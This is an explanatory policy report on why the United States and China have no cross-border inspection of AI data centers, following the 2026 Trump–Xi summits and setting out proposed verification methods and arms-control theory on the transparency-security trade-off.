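# Cross-border inspection of AI data centers: why governments refuse it and what might make it acceptable

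## What is cross-border inspection of AI data centers, and does any exist between the United States and China?

In a cross-border inspection of an AI data center, people from outside the country enter a site where companies or the state train and run large AI models, for a visit or a longer stay, to check facts there. The country where the site stands is the host state, and the country that sends the inspectors or receives their findings is the inspecting state. Inspection is one part of verification, the process by which governments judge whether another government is keeping a commitment. Verification also uses satellite images, intelligence, trade records and the host state's declarations (its formal statements of what it has and does).

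No cross-border inspection of AI data centers exists between the United States and China. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and promised to talk about AI risk and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Neither promise gives either country inspection rights.

### What a data center holds

An AI data center is a large building full of AI chips, the processors on which developers train and run large AI models. The biggest sites hold tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips. A fast network connects the chips so that they can work together on one calculation. The building also needs a power supply large enough for a town and equipment to remove the heat.

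A visitor could learn a good deal from this hardware, but the data stored on it is more valuable. A training run, the calculation that produces an AI model from data, leaves behind the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and they are easy to carry. The Chinese developer Z.AI has been working on a flagship model, GLM-5.5, with roughly three trillion parameters (approximately the number of weights), according to Fraza's *США обмежують доступ китайських компаній до обчислювальних потужностей для ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a Reuters report. At two bytes each, the weights would take up about six terabytes, which fits on a single commercial drive. The machines may also hold customers' data. Cloud companies rent them to banks, hospitals and ministries, so someone inspecting a country's AI work may be standing next to machines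 that store unrelated records.

Governments treat the large sites as strategic because compute, the amount of calculation a developer can use, strongly affects what it can build and when. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, has relied on rented data centers abroad. Fraza also reports that the company expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to all of these sites. In mid-November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, signed a declaration on AI supply chains. VOA (2026), the US government's broadcaster, reported that they will work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology and count energy and computer networks among the infrastructure to protect.

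It is less clear how large a lead the American side wants. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough and getting no clear answer. Qian concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". On that view, letting any foreigner look inside a leading data center could reduce the lead, whatever the inspection was meant to check.

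### What there would be to check

Inspectors need a commitment to check against. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers two kinds of breach: prohibited data centers, such as those that exceed a cap on computing capacity, and prohibited training runs. An agreement could limit the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure compute, in a training run. It could also restrict the training data or the algorithms.

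Suppose an agreement capped training runs at 10^25 FLOP, about what the most powerful models of 2024 took, though developers have since passed that figure. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would together perform 4 × 10^18 a second and reach the cap in about 29 days. An inspector looking at the racks could not tell whether the chips had spent those days on one forbidden training run or on answering customers' questions. Wasil and colleagues therefore think that site visits could catch unauthorized training only if the chips kept some log of their own activity, which would require a further agreement about hardware. Inspectors could much more easily count chips and judge the size of a site.

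Two governments might also make a less ambitious commitment, such as only declaring their large training runs without capping them. Inspectors would then compare the declarations with what they found. Or the governments might agree to a safety rule, such as a duty to test models before release or to guard the weights against theft. Inspectors would then work more like auditors, reading records and interviewing staff.

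Governments can do some checking without the host state's permission. National technical means are a state's own methods of watching from outside, such as satellites and signals intelligence; Wasil and colleagues extend the term to include whistleblowers, customs records and financial intelligence. Infrared cameras can detect the heat that chips give off, and an estimate of a site's electricity use can be converted into an estimate of the FLOP it performs. The conversion is rough and may reveal only large violations. A government could also hide a data center by putting it underground, pumping its heat into a lake, placing it inside a power plant or spreading the work over several smaller sites, so there is interest in sending inspectors as well.

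Arms control has a settled vocabulary for that:

- In a routine inspection, inspectors visit sites that the host state has declared, on a schedule or within a yearly quota, and check them against the declaration.
- A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, declared or not, at another party's request.
- Managed access means inspection under limits that the two sides agree on the spot, such as covered equipment or a fixed route through the building, so that the host can protect secrets unrelated to the question.

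The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has rules for all of these. No agreement applies any of them to AI data centers in the United States or China.

### Whose inspector

People use the word "inspector" for three quite different visitors, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another.

A regulator may inspect sites abroad to enforce its own country's law. The US State Department's Blue Lantern program, which Wasil and colleagues offer as a precedent for tracking AI hardware, checks foreign buyers of American arms before the department grants a licence and again after shipment. The United States has leverage because a buyer who refuses a check can expect trouble getting the next licence. The buyer's government gets no matching right to inspect in the United States.

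A treaty partner's inspectors can visit because the two governments have promised each other access, usually on equal terms. The inspectors work for the rival government and report to it. American and Russian officers visited each other's nuclear missile bases in this way under the START treaties.

An international inspector works for an organization to which both states belong, and may be a national of neither. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose staff check what states say about their nuclear activities. This arrangement means neither state has to admit the other's employees, but it doesn't settle what the agency may report to its members or how well it keeps secrets.

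The distinction matters for the United States and China because either government could accept one kind of inspector and refuse the others. An American export official in a Chinese data center, a Chinese official in an American data center under a treaty, and a technician from some future AI agency in either country would each enter on a different legal basis and report the findings to a different authority.

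### The three summits of 2026

The first meeting took place in Beijing in May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers 200 Boeing aircraft, soybeans, beef, poultry and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters on 19 May that the two leaders had "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue about it.

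Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to talk about AI, but some news aggregators have reported that they signed an AI "safety pact" there. Neither government's account supports this, and it would be strange for the American list to include poultry but omit a signed pact. According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters was still reporting the AI dialogue as a plan on 21 July.

The United States and China took limited steps on AI in September. On the 20th, in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that chip export controls were not part of the discussion. Xi made a state visit to Washington from the 23rd to the 25th. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026)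 lists AI as item seven. Under that item, the governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents.

The White House published almost the same three sentences, but with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", wherever the Chinese text has "AI". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two versions side by side. Trump dislikes the older term, and his administration has dropped it. Yeni Safak's *US and China reach $30B tariff consensus* (2026) reported a White House announcement that both countries would use the new one. But a Chinese ministry spokesperson said only that Beijing "respects the US side's wording", in a statement carried by Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Chinese official documents still use "artificial intelligence".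 The "SI Dialogue" and the "AI Dialogue" are therefore the same. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a machine far more capable than any human, but American official texts use "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general.

Both September steps are confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make a rival's conduct more visible or predictable without limiting it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. That seems right. With no limit on either side's AI work, there was nothing for an inspector to verify.

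Bessent raised expectations somewhat before the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. On 10 November he said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing testing methods falls well short of letting the other side watch a test. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more communication and coordination against safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. It also announces an "action plan" for the relationship as a whole. It does not mention the dialogue session due that month, shared testing methods or the incident channel.

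The most concrete claim about Shenzhen comes from Bessent alone. He told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower agreement that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from Shenzhen includes the new understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. A promise with no agreed text would be hard to check, especially one about what happens inside a rival's chain of command.

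That week, Trump told the leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported both remarks.

### Does the incident channel work?

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, had discussed the mechanism in September, but as of mid-November it was not yet operating and the two governments relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, VOA reported, citing Reuters.

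The governments also have not published a definition of an "incident". Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked in comments to the news agency AFP whether the word would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. The Straits Times carried his remark in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, along with a harder problem from the researcher Christopher LaRoche. If one country's AI agents, programs that carry out online tasks on their own, got into sensitive infrastructure in the other, LaRoche thought it unclear how the first government would assure the second that the attack was not deliberate. A working channel would carry that assurance quickly, but the government receiving it would need inspection, or some substitute for it, to test whether it was true.

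AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported Trump's statement that Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. This next meeting would be their fourth of the year. Expectations for AI are low. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that safety talks had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips that allegedly reached China, because Beijing sees infighting in Washington and does not know whom to talk to. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution was more hopeful about talks, because Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to approve them. But Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI, which would normally involve inspectors, was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

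## What would inspectors do inside a data center, and what else would they learn?

No agreement on inspecting AI data centers exists yet, so the procedures exist only in researchers' proposals. Two of the most detailed come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the possible methods and estimates how soon each could work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) builds many of them into a draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a drastic limit given that DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model in 2025, took three times as much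 compute to train. But an agreement with a much higher cap would need most of the same inspection rules.

The table sets out an inspection in its likely order. Collateral information is whatever an inspector learns beyond the fact in question.

| Step | Claim it can check | Main limit | Collateral information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the declaration and building plans | The site matches its description | Covers only sites the host chose to list | Room for expansion, backup power, security layout |
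| Count chips and read serial numbers | The declared chips are there | Does not show what the chips did | Suppliers, and how many of the best chips the developer could get |
| Apply seals and cameras | Nobody has added, removed or opened chips since the last visit | Repairs break seals, and a seal shows tampering only afterwards | Staff routines, failure rates, new equipment |
| Trace the network | Whether the chips could train a large model together | Several sites can share one training run | The developer's network design |
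| Read power and usage logs | How hard and how long the chips worked | Operators can doctor logs, and power readings do not identify the task | Customers, demand, timing of the next model |
| Read code and data for a declared training run | The run has the declared size and purpose | The chips may be running different code | Training methods, data, possibly the model weights |
| Interview staff | People's accounts match the records | Staff may lie | Key people and research plans |

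### Counting the hardware

The draft by Scher and colleagues would give each government 120 days to hand over a register of every group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia data-center chip from 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list locations, chip types, quantities, serial numbers and network connections. Each government would update it at least every 90 days.

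Inspectors can first check the register against building plans. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before any cooling. If a site declares 10,000 chips but has a 40-megawatt substation, inspectors would have reason to ask why, though the owner may simply be planning to expand. The same documents would help an attacker. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in keeping chips in known, concentrated places, where governments could disable them more easily. Their draft also permits military action against AI hardware as a last resort, so a defense ministry might reasonably regard such a register as a target list.

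Inside the hall, inspectors would compare serial numbers with the register. They could check a random sample, as Scher and Thiergart propose, instead of every chip. If 100 of 10,000 declared chips were missing, an inspector who looked for 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the missing ones. If only ten were missing, the chance would fall to about 26%, but ten chips would contribute almost nothing to a large training run. Sampling from the register wouldn't reveal undeclared chips. To find those, inspectors would have to pick positions in the racks and check that the chips there are on the register.

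Serial numbers could be especially awkward for China. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into the country by late 2025. An American inspector with a list of serial numbers could try to trace each chip back to its first buyer, although the buyer's identity is irrelevant to the size of a training run.

The count starts to go out of date as soon as the inspectors leave, so they would seal the equipment and install cameras. The IAEA already does this at nuclear sites, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. It is harder in data centers because hardware fails and technicians replace it. The draft would treat a broken chip as a working one until someone certifies its destruction, and would require 14 days' notice before a planned transfer so that inspectors could watch. Scher and Thiergart want the cameras pointed at the chips to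 catch changes to the hardware. Even so, a camera in a working data center will record a good deal about who comes in and what they install.

Inspectors could learn from the wiring what the chips could do together. To train a large model, thousands of chips must constantly exchange updates over very fast links. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, needs only dozens to a few hundred closely linked chips. Two governments could base a rule on this difference. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. These groups could answer text questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing any code.

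That is probably the most attractive idea in their survey for a government worried about secrets, but the slow links could also hamper permitted work with images and video. Another weakness is that engineers are getting better at training over slow links, including links between buildings. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a state that replaces one site of 100,000 chips with 20 sites of 5,000. Even if this made the training run 30% more expensive, a government that wanted to cheat could afford it.

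Scher and Thiergart rate chip counting and the network limits as highly feasible within a year, and joint monitoring of a site's gates as highly feasible within two, meaning that they know of no major technological hurdle. They assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the September 11 attacks, so the ratings are estimates of what engineers could do if governments had already agreed to let them.

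### From a count of chips to a training run

Suppose again that an agreement caps training runs at 10^25 FLOP. An inspector who wants to know whether a site has broken the cap needs four numbers:

compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's maximum speed that it achieves in practice. As an illustration, take the 10,000 chips from the earlier example. Each can perform 10^15 operations a second, and they run at 40% utilization for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds:

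10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

An inspector can count the chips and use their model number and the maker's specifications to find their maximum speed. That speed depends on the number format the developer used, which only the code shows. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization, and on their figures 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days. With 16-bit numbers and the same utilization, it would take about twice as long.

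Inspectors can't tell from the hardware how heavily the chips were used or for how long. If the operator says that the chips averaged 20% utilization over those 30 days, the total drops to 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the cap. To check that claim, inspectors would need logs, power readings or someone on site throughout. Even exact figures for utilization and time would give only the total for the whole hall, and inspectors would need logs or code to divide it among separate jobs.

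Counting chips does set an upper limit on how much computing a site can do. A site with 100 of these chips would need more than three years at full speed to reach the cap with 16-bit numbers, and about half that with 8-bit ones. Inspectors could clear such a site quickly and spend their time elsewhere if they were confident it was not one of many sites working together.

At the large sites, better meters alone could not rule out a hidden training run. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat some operations during training to save memory. A developer could honestly declare a training run of 10^25 FLOP while the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The extra 5 × 10^24 might come from these repeated operations, or from a second training run half the size of the first. The inspector would have to understand the developer's software to tell which.

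### Logs, code and staff

Cloud companies already keep much of the data an inspector would want, because they need it for billing. Their records cover hours of chip use, types of chip, power draw and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates these records as usable now, but they cover only each company's own business and leave out chips that a developer or a ministry runs for itself. A cloud company's usage log would also show an inspector who its customers are. At a developer's own site, a rival who learned that nearly every chip had spent a month on one job would know that a new model was coming.

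Operators can falsify logs, so inspectors would compare them with power readings. But Ansari notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation or financial modeling. Software that combines power with other signals has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy, though the operators of those systems were not trying to fool it. Scher and Thiergart think a state could disguise training as inference if it accepted roughly a 20% loss of speed. Chips could eventually measure their own work. Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

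An inspector who reads the code can skip much of this inference from outside. Code review needs little new technology, and Scher and Thiergart treat access and technology as partial substitutes, because inspectors can use simpler equipment when a host is willing to show them more. For a developer this is a bad trade, because the code contains the methods that make its models better than its competitors'. Code review is also not conclusive, since it could be hard for inspectors to be sure that the code they read is the code running on the chips.

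Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors physically at the site, and either side could refuse. The developer would first have to provide all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the run's FLOP. As protections, the host would supervise access to the data, and inspectors could not take data or storage devices away.

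Other articles of the draft weaken those protections. A government would have to give the treaty's technical body copies of the model on request, including the finished one, and the technical body would have to pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering. Read literally, these provisions would deliver each country's model weights to the other. The loss might be tolerable under the draft's own cap, since the models would be well behind the best ones, but it would not be under a cap of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, and negotiators would then have to rewrite these provisions.

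Wasil and colleagues suggested a more limited arrangement in 2024, which would give inspectors enough access to rule out an unauthorized training run but not enough to see exactly what tasks the chips perform. They did not work out how to limit access in this way. They also wanted inspectors to check that a site follows its security rules. That would be useful if the agreement included a duty to protect model weights, but inspectors who examine a site's defenses against theft will also learn where they are weak.

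Interviews are the cheapest step, but the answers are the hardest evidence to evaluate. Inspectors could ask engineers what they worked on in a given month and compare their answers with the logs. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors a right to interview staff, and suggests that officials from the researcher's own country could sit in to prevent misconduct. This would protect the engineer from a foreign inspector, but an engineer might not want to report a violation in front of their own government. The inspectors would also learn who the important people are, which is valuable to an intelligence service or a recruiter.

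Scher also considers auditors who stay full time at the most important companies, as regulators have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Another of Scher's options is to have an AI system read the code and report only breaches to the human inspectors. This would reveal less, provided both governments trusted the AI system and could tell that it had been given all the code.

Scher and colleagues propose continuous verification of the chips at every registered site, possibly using inspectors, cameras and power readings. They make an exception for military and intelligence data centers, where foreign inspectors might get less physical access and rely more on automated checks. Either government seems unlikely to sign without that exception, but it would leave inspectors seeing least at the sites where a rival would most expect secret work.

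### Sites that nobody declared

Inspectors with complete access to every declared site could confirm that the host's declaration is accurate about those sites, but not that the host had declared every site.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates finding hidden data centers from inspecting known ones, where inspectors check declared uses and account for the remaining chip time. Equipment in or beside the chips could do much of this checking. To find hidden sites, the paper proposes relying mainly on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies, with satellite images as a less robust supplement. Whistleblower programs need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

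The size of a group of chips makes a great difference. The table combines Scher and colleagues' judgments about which groups outsiders could find with their estimates of how fast each could train a model. The last column extends their arithmetic to a cap of 10^25 FLOP.

| Hidden chips (H100s or equivalent) | Could outsiders find them? | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours | 1.2 days |
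| 10,000 | Probably | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 4 months |
| 100 | With difficulty | 4 months | 3 years |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips, which intelligence agencies might well miss, could break the draft's cap in under two weeks. A cap ten times higher would give the agencies four months to find it. But a higher cap permits more capable models, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so hidden sites would become more useful over time even without added chips.

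Restrictions on research would be even harder to check. Scher cites a finding that developers needed the capacity of fewer than eight H100 chips to work out about half of the new techniques behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should track chips rather than rely on searching for data centers. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, few of which hold AI chips, but the most advanced chips come from fewer than 20 factories. If inspectors recorded each chip as it left the factory, they could subtract the chips at declared sites and those that owners had certifiably destroyed. They would then know roughly how much compute was missing.

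This would work much better for new chips than for the millions already in use, which nobody has tracked centrally. If the smuggling estimate is right, the H100s that entered China illegally could fill between ten and a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each. Beijing may know where they are, and most may be in ordinary commercial data centers, but an American analyst could not assume that. China also makes its own AI chips, so the subtraction would work there only if Beijing admitted inspectors to its chip factories as well as its data centers.

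Chip records, satellite images or a whistleblower might identify a suspicious building, but inspectors would still have to go inside. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter, since smelters use about as much electricity as a large data center and could conceal one. Their draft also allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, at any suspected site, with access within 24 hours.

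Under the draft treaty, a challenge inspection would need consensus in the executive council, whose first two members would be the United States and China. Either government could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory, which is a serious flaw. Scher points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the suspected state no right to refuse a challenge inspection. However, no member of that convention has ever requested one.

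During the 24 hours, foreign officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, so the host would struggle to remove thousands of chips unnoticed. But an operator could stop a training run and delete its logs in much less than a day, without anyone leaving the building.

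## Why can more openness make a deal harder?

Most steps that would help an inspector catch a violation would also reveal something the host state would rather hide. Arms control scholars call this the transparency-security trade-off. The host has to give enough access to show that it is keeping a commitment, but not so much that the inspecting state could use what it learns in a war or an arms race. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, so two governments that would each gain from a deal cannot make one.

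In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) use the trade-off to explain why rivals don't agree to stop arms races, even though stopping could often save them money. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state that wants to prove it is not cheating can let its rival inspect.

### From fear of cheating to fear of inspectors

Their model works roughly like this:

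1. Two states disagree over something they both want. One of them, here the host, can try to build new weapons in secret. The other can respond by arming too, imposing sanctions or attacking, all of which are costly.
2. Without a deal, the host tries to arm, because it could then demand more. It also keeps inspectors out. It gains nothing by hiding the weapons program, which its rival takes for granted, but inspectors might find out how to defeat it.
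3. A deal could save both sides these costs. The host gives up the new weapons, and its rival offers better terms in return and withdraws them if it catches the host cheating.
4. The host will comply only if its rival is likely enough to catch it. This sets a minimum level of access.
5. Inspectors also learn things that would help their own government in a conflict. If they learn too much, that government may do better by breaking the deal and using its new advantage. The host can see this coming, so there is also a maximum level of access.
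6. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible.

The minimum depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Leaving aside a small discount for delay, the host will comply when

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ pG − k

Here p is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the inspecting state detects an attempt that has not succeeded. S is the most the deal can offer the host beyond what it would get without a deal. G is what the host would gain from the weapons, and k is the cost of trying to build them. For illustration, suppose p is 10%, S is 4 and k is 1. The inspecting state then needs at least a 44% chance of detection if the weapons are worth 30 to the host, and at least 72% if they are worth 40. So if governments expect advanced AI to be more decisive, an inspecting state is likely to want more access.

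Without the trade-off, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting cheating is, because the host can admit more inspectors at no loss to itself until it would gain nothing by cheating. Coe and Vaynman assume that enough access would make detection certain. That assumption is optimistic for AI, because a government could easily hide a small site or delete its logs. They also extend the model to two states that inspect each other, as the United States and China presumably would. In that version, a severe trade-off for either state is enough to prevent a deal.

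### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a deal to limit training runs is worth 6 units of security to the host, and the inspecting state insists on an 80% chance of detecting a violation. The two governments consider four levels of access. All the figures are invented.

| Level of access | Chance of detecting cheating | Cost to the host | Enough for the inspecting state? | Acceptable to the host? |
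|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declarations and checks at the gate | 30% | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2. Counting chips | 60% | 3 | No | Yes |
| 3. Logs and power readings | 85% | 7 | Yes | No |
| 4. Code and interviews | 95% | 12 | Yes | No |

The host would accept only the first two levels and the inspecting state only the last two, so there is no deal, even though both governments may be sincere.

Suppose engineers find a way to check the logs without showing inspectors who the customers are or when the next model is due. If this filtering reduces the third level's harm to the host from 7 to 5 and detection stays at 85%, the host comes out 1 unit ahead and a deal becomes possible. If it reduces the harm only to 6.5, inspection is safer but the host will still refuse.

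The example simplifies the model by treating the danger that a rival will exploit what it learns as a fixed loss. Real governments have no units for measuring such losses, and two ministries in the same government could easily disagree about whether a loss is 5 or 7.

### Three rivalries

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three rivalries that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The first is the competition among the great powers between the world wars. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch the shipyard. The same powers failed to limit armies and aircraft. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so governments would have needed inspectors. But a host may be as anxious to hide weakness as strength, and Britain didn't want them.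 The Admiralty warned that inspectors would discover how low some British stocks of war material had fallen. Others in the government feared that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

In Iraq, Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors even after suspending his banned weapons programs, because he feared the inspectors would help the United States overthrow him.

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal, and American officials privately did not want the inspections at their own plants either. In 1972 the two countries signed SALT I without inspectors. By then American satellites could count missile silos and submarines, so the agreement limited those rather than the missiles themselves. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned intermediate-range missiles, did need inspectors because the missiles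 were mobile. It gave each side continuous access to the gates of only one factory in the other country. At the Soviet factory, American inspectors used a scanner to distinguish banned missiles from similar permitted ones without opening the canisters.

The interwar case is the most persuasive because the same governments accepted limits on one kind of weapon and refused them on others while their political relations were the same. Coe and Vaynman also checked whether governments had simply been trying to limit offensive weapons, and found little support for this in the records. The INF case is harder to interpret. Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals had been using secrecy to hide disorganization, and so decided that inspections were fairly harmless. But Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted better relations with the West, which gave him a reason to find the deal's risks acceptable.

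### Where AI data centers fit

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask why some technologies are easier to control than others. They rate 24 military technologies, some in more than one period, on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how it is developed, where it is deployed and how fast it can be converted. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely a technology is used, the more unrelated secrets an inspector is likely to come across.

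| Military and civilian uses | Range of uses | Cases | Example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | Long-range missiles after 1970 | Limits, at first without inspectors |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Production of nuclear material | Some agreements, including intrusive inspections |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | Warships | Many limits, with outside monitoring or restricted inspections |
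| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | Cyber weapons, biotechnology | Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system.

Vaynman and Volpe also think a change in Soviet practice helped make SALT I possible, independently of better satellites. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union kept its missiles in hardened silos and launched its space rockets from well-known open sites, so American analysts could easily tell them apart. The satellite explanation and this one are compatible, and they suggest two ways to reduce the need for inspectors at data centers. Governments could get better at watching from outside, or they could make permitted computing look different from forbidden computing. The small groups of chips with slow links between them would do the latter.

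Vaynman and Volpe expect the obstacles to be insurmountable for AI in general. Their data don't test this directly because the data leave out components such as microprocessors, and their forecast is more about AI software than the buildings that run it. So it makes sense to place the data centers on each scale separately.

Military and civilian uses of a data center are very hard to tell apart because both can run on the same chips, and an operator can switch between them by starting a different program. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that one model could write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon without any change that an inspector could see. That would be a decisive objection to a ban on military AI, but a weaker one to a cap on training compute, which would apply to civilian and military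 work alike. To enforce a cap, inspectors would need to know only whether a training run was too large, which the chip count and the wiring could suggest but not prove.

Integration is high for AI data centers because unrelated customers share the machines and both governments expect AI to matter in most industries and much of their armed forces. Scher and Thiergart want developers to build AI data centers away from ordinary ones and from sensitive military sites, which would at least keep inspectors away from unrelated records. But a site that only trained models would still hold the model weights and training methods. The American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared for its trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites this lobbying in recommending that inspectors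 visit only the largest clusters and that negotiators design the visits to protect trade secrets.

Most rules that would require inspectors to look at logs, code or data therefore fall in the dead zone. A rule that only required them to count chips at large, separate sites would be near its edge. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay for the website War on the Rocks, likewise places frontier computing between a missile silo and a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The building is large and stays put, like the silo, but the work inside it is more like the fermenter's.

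### How the problems feed each other

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, imagines an agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain size. Neither would have to stop developing AI. A joint technical office would check records of chip use and could ask for managed access if something looked wrong.

The host would worry about what its rival could infer from these records. Even totals might show how often a developer runs experiments or how quickly the country could gather computing power in a crisis. So the host would hand over less, which would leave the rival less sure that the host was complying. Better analysis software could restore some of that confidence, but it could also extract more secrets from the same data. The rival could also store the data and analyze it later with software that doesn't exist yet,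 so the host would assume the worst and restrict access further, even as the rival asked for more.

Domestic opponents could make this worse by presenting every conceivable way of cheating as proof that an agreement is unverifiable. No instrument can determine how much doubt a government should accept. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were still arguing over whether a nuclear test ban needed seven inspections a year or three. If opponents raised the standard in the example from 80% to 90%, only the fourth level of access would meet it, at a cost of 12, and the engineers' filtering of the logs would no longer help.

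Each step in Daley's argument is plausible, but the essay does not show that the loop has to keep going. A small restriction might create only a little more doubt and a modest new demand, and the two sides could then settle. Demands can also shrink, because a government that has to accept the same inspections it demands has a reason to ask for less. In the INF talks, American negotiators first asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". Critics in Washington called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviets inspect a cereal plant. The negotiators asked for less after thinking harder about having Soviet inspectors in American factories.

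### What a filter would have to do

Daley's main remedy is a requirement called filterability. An inspection system should separate the answer to the compliance question from all other information, and the host should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise to ignore other secrets.

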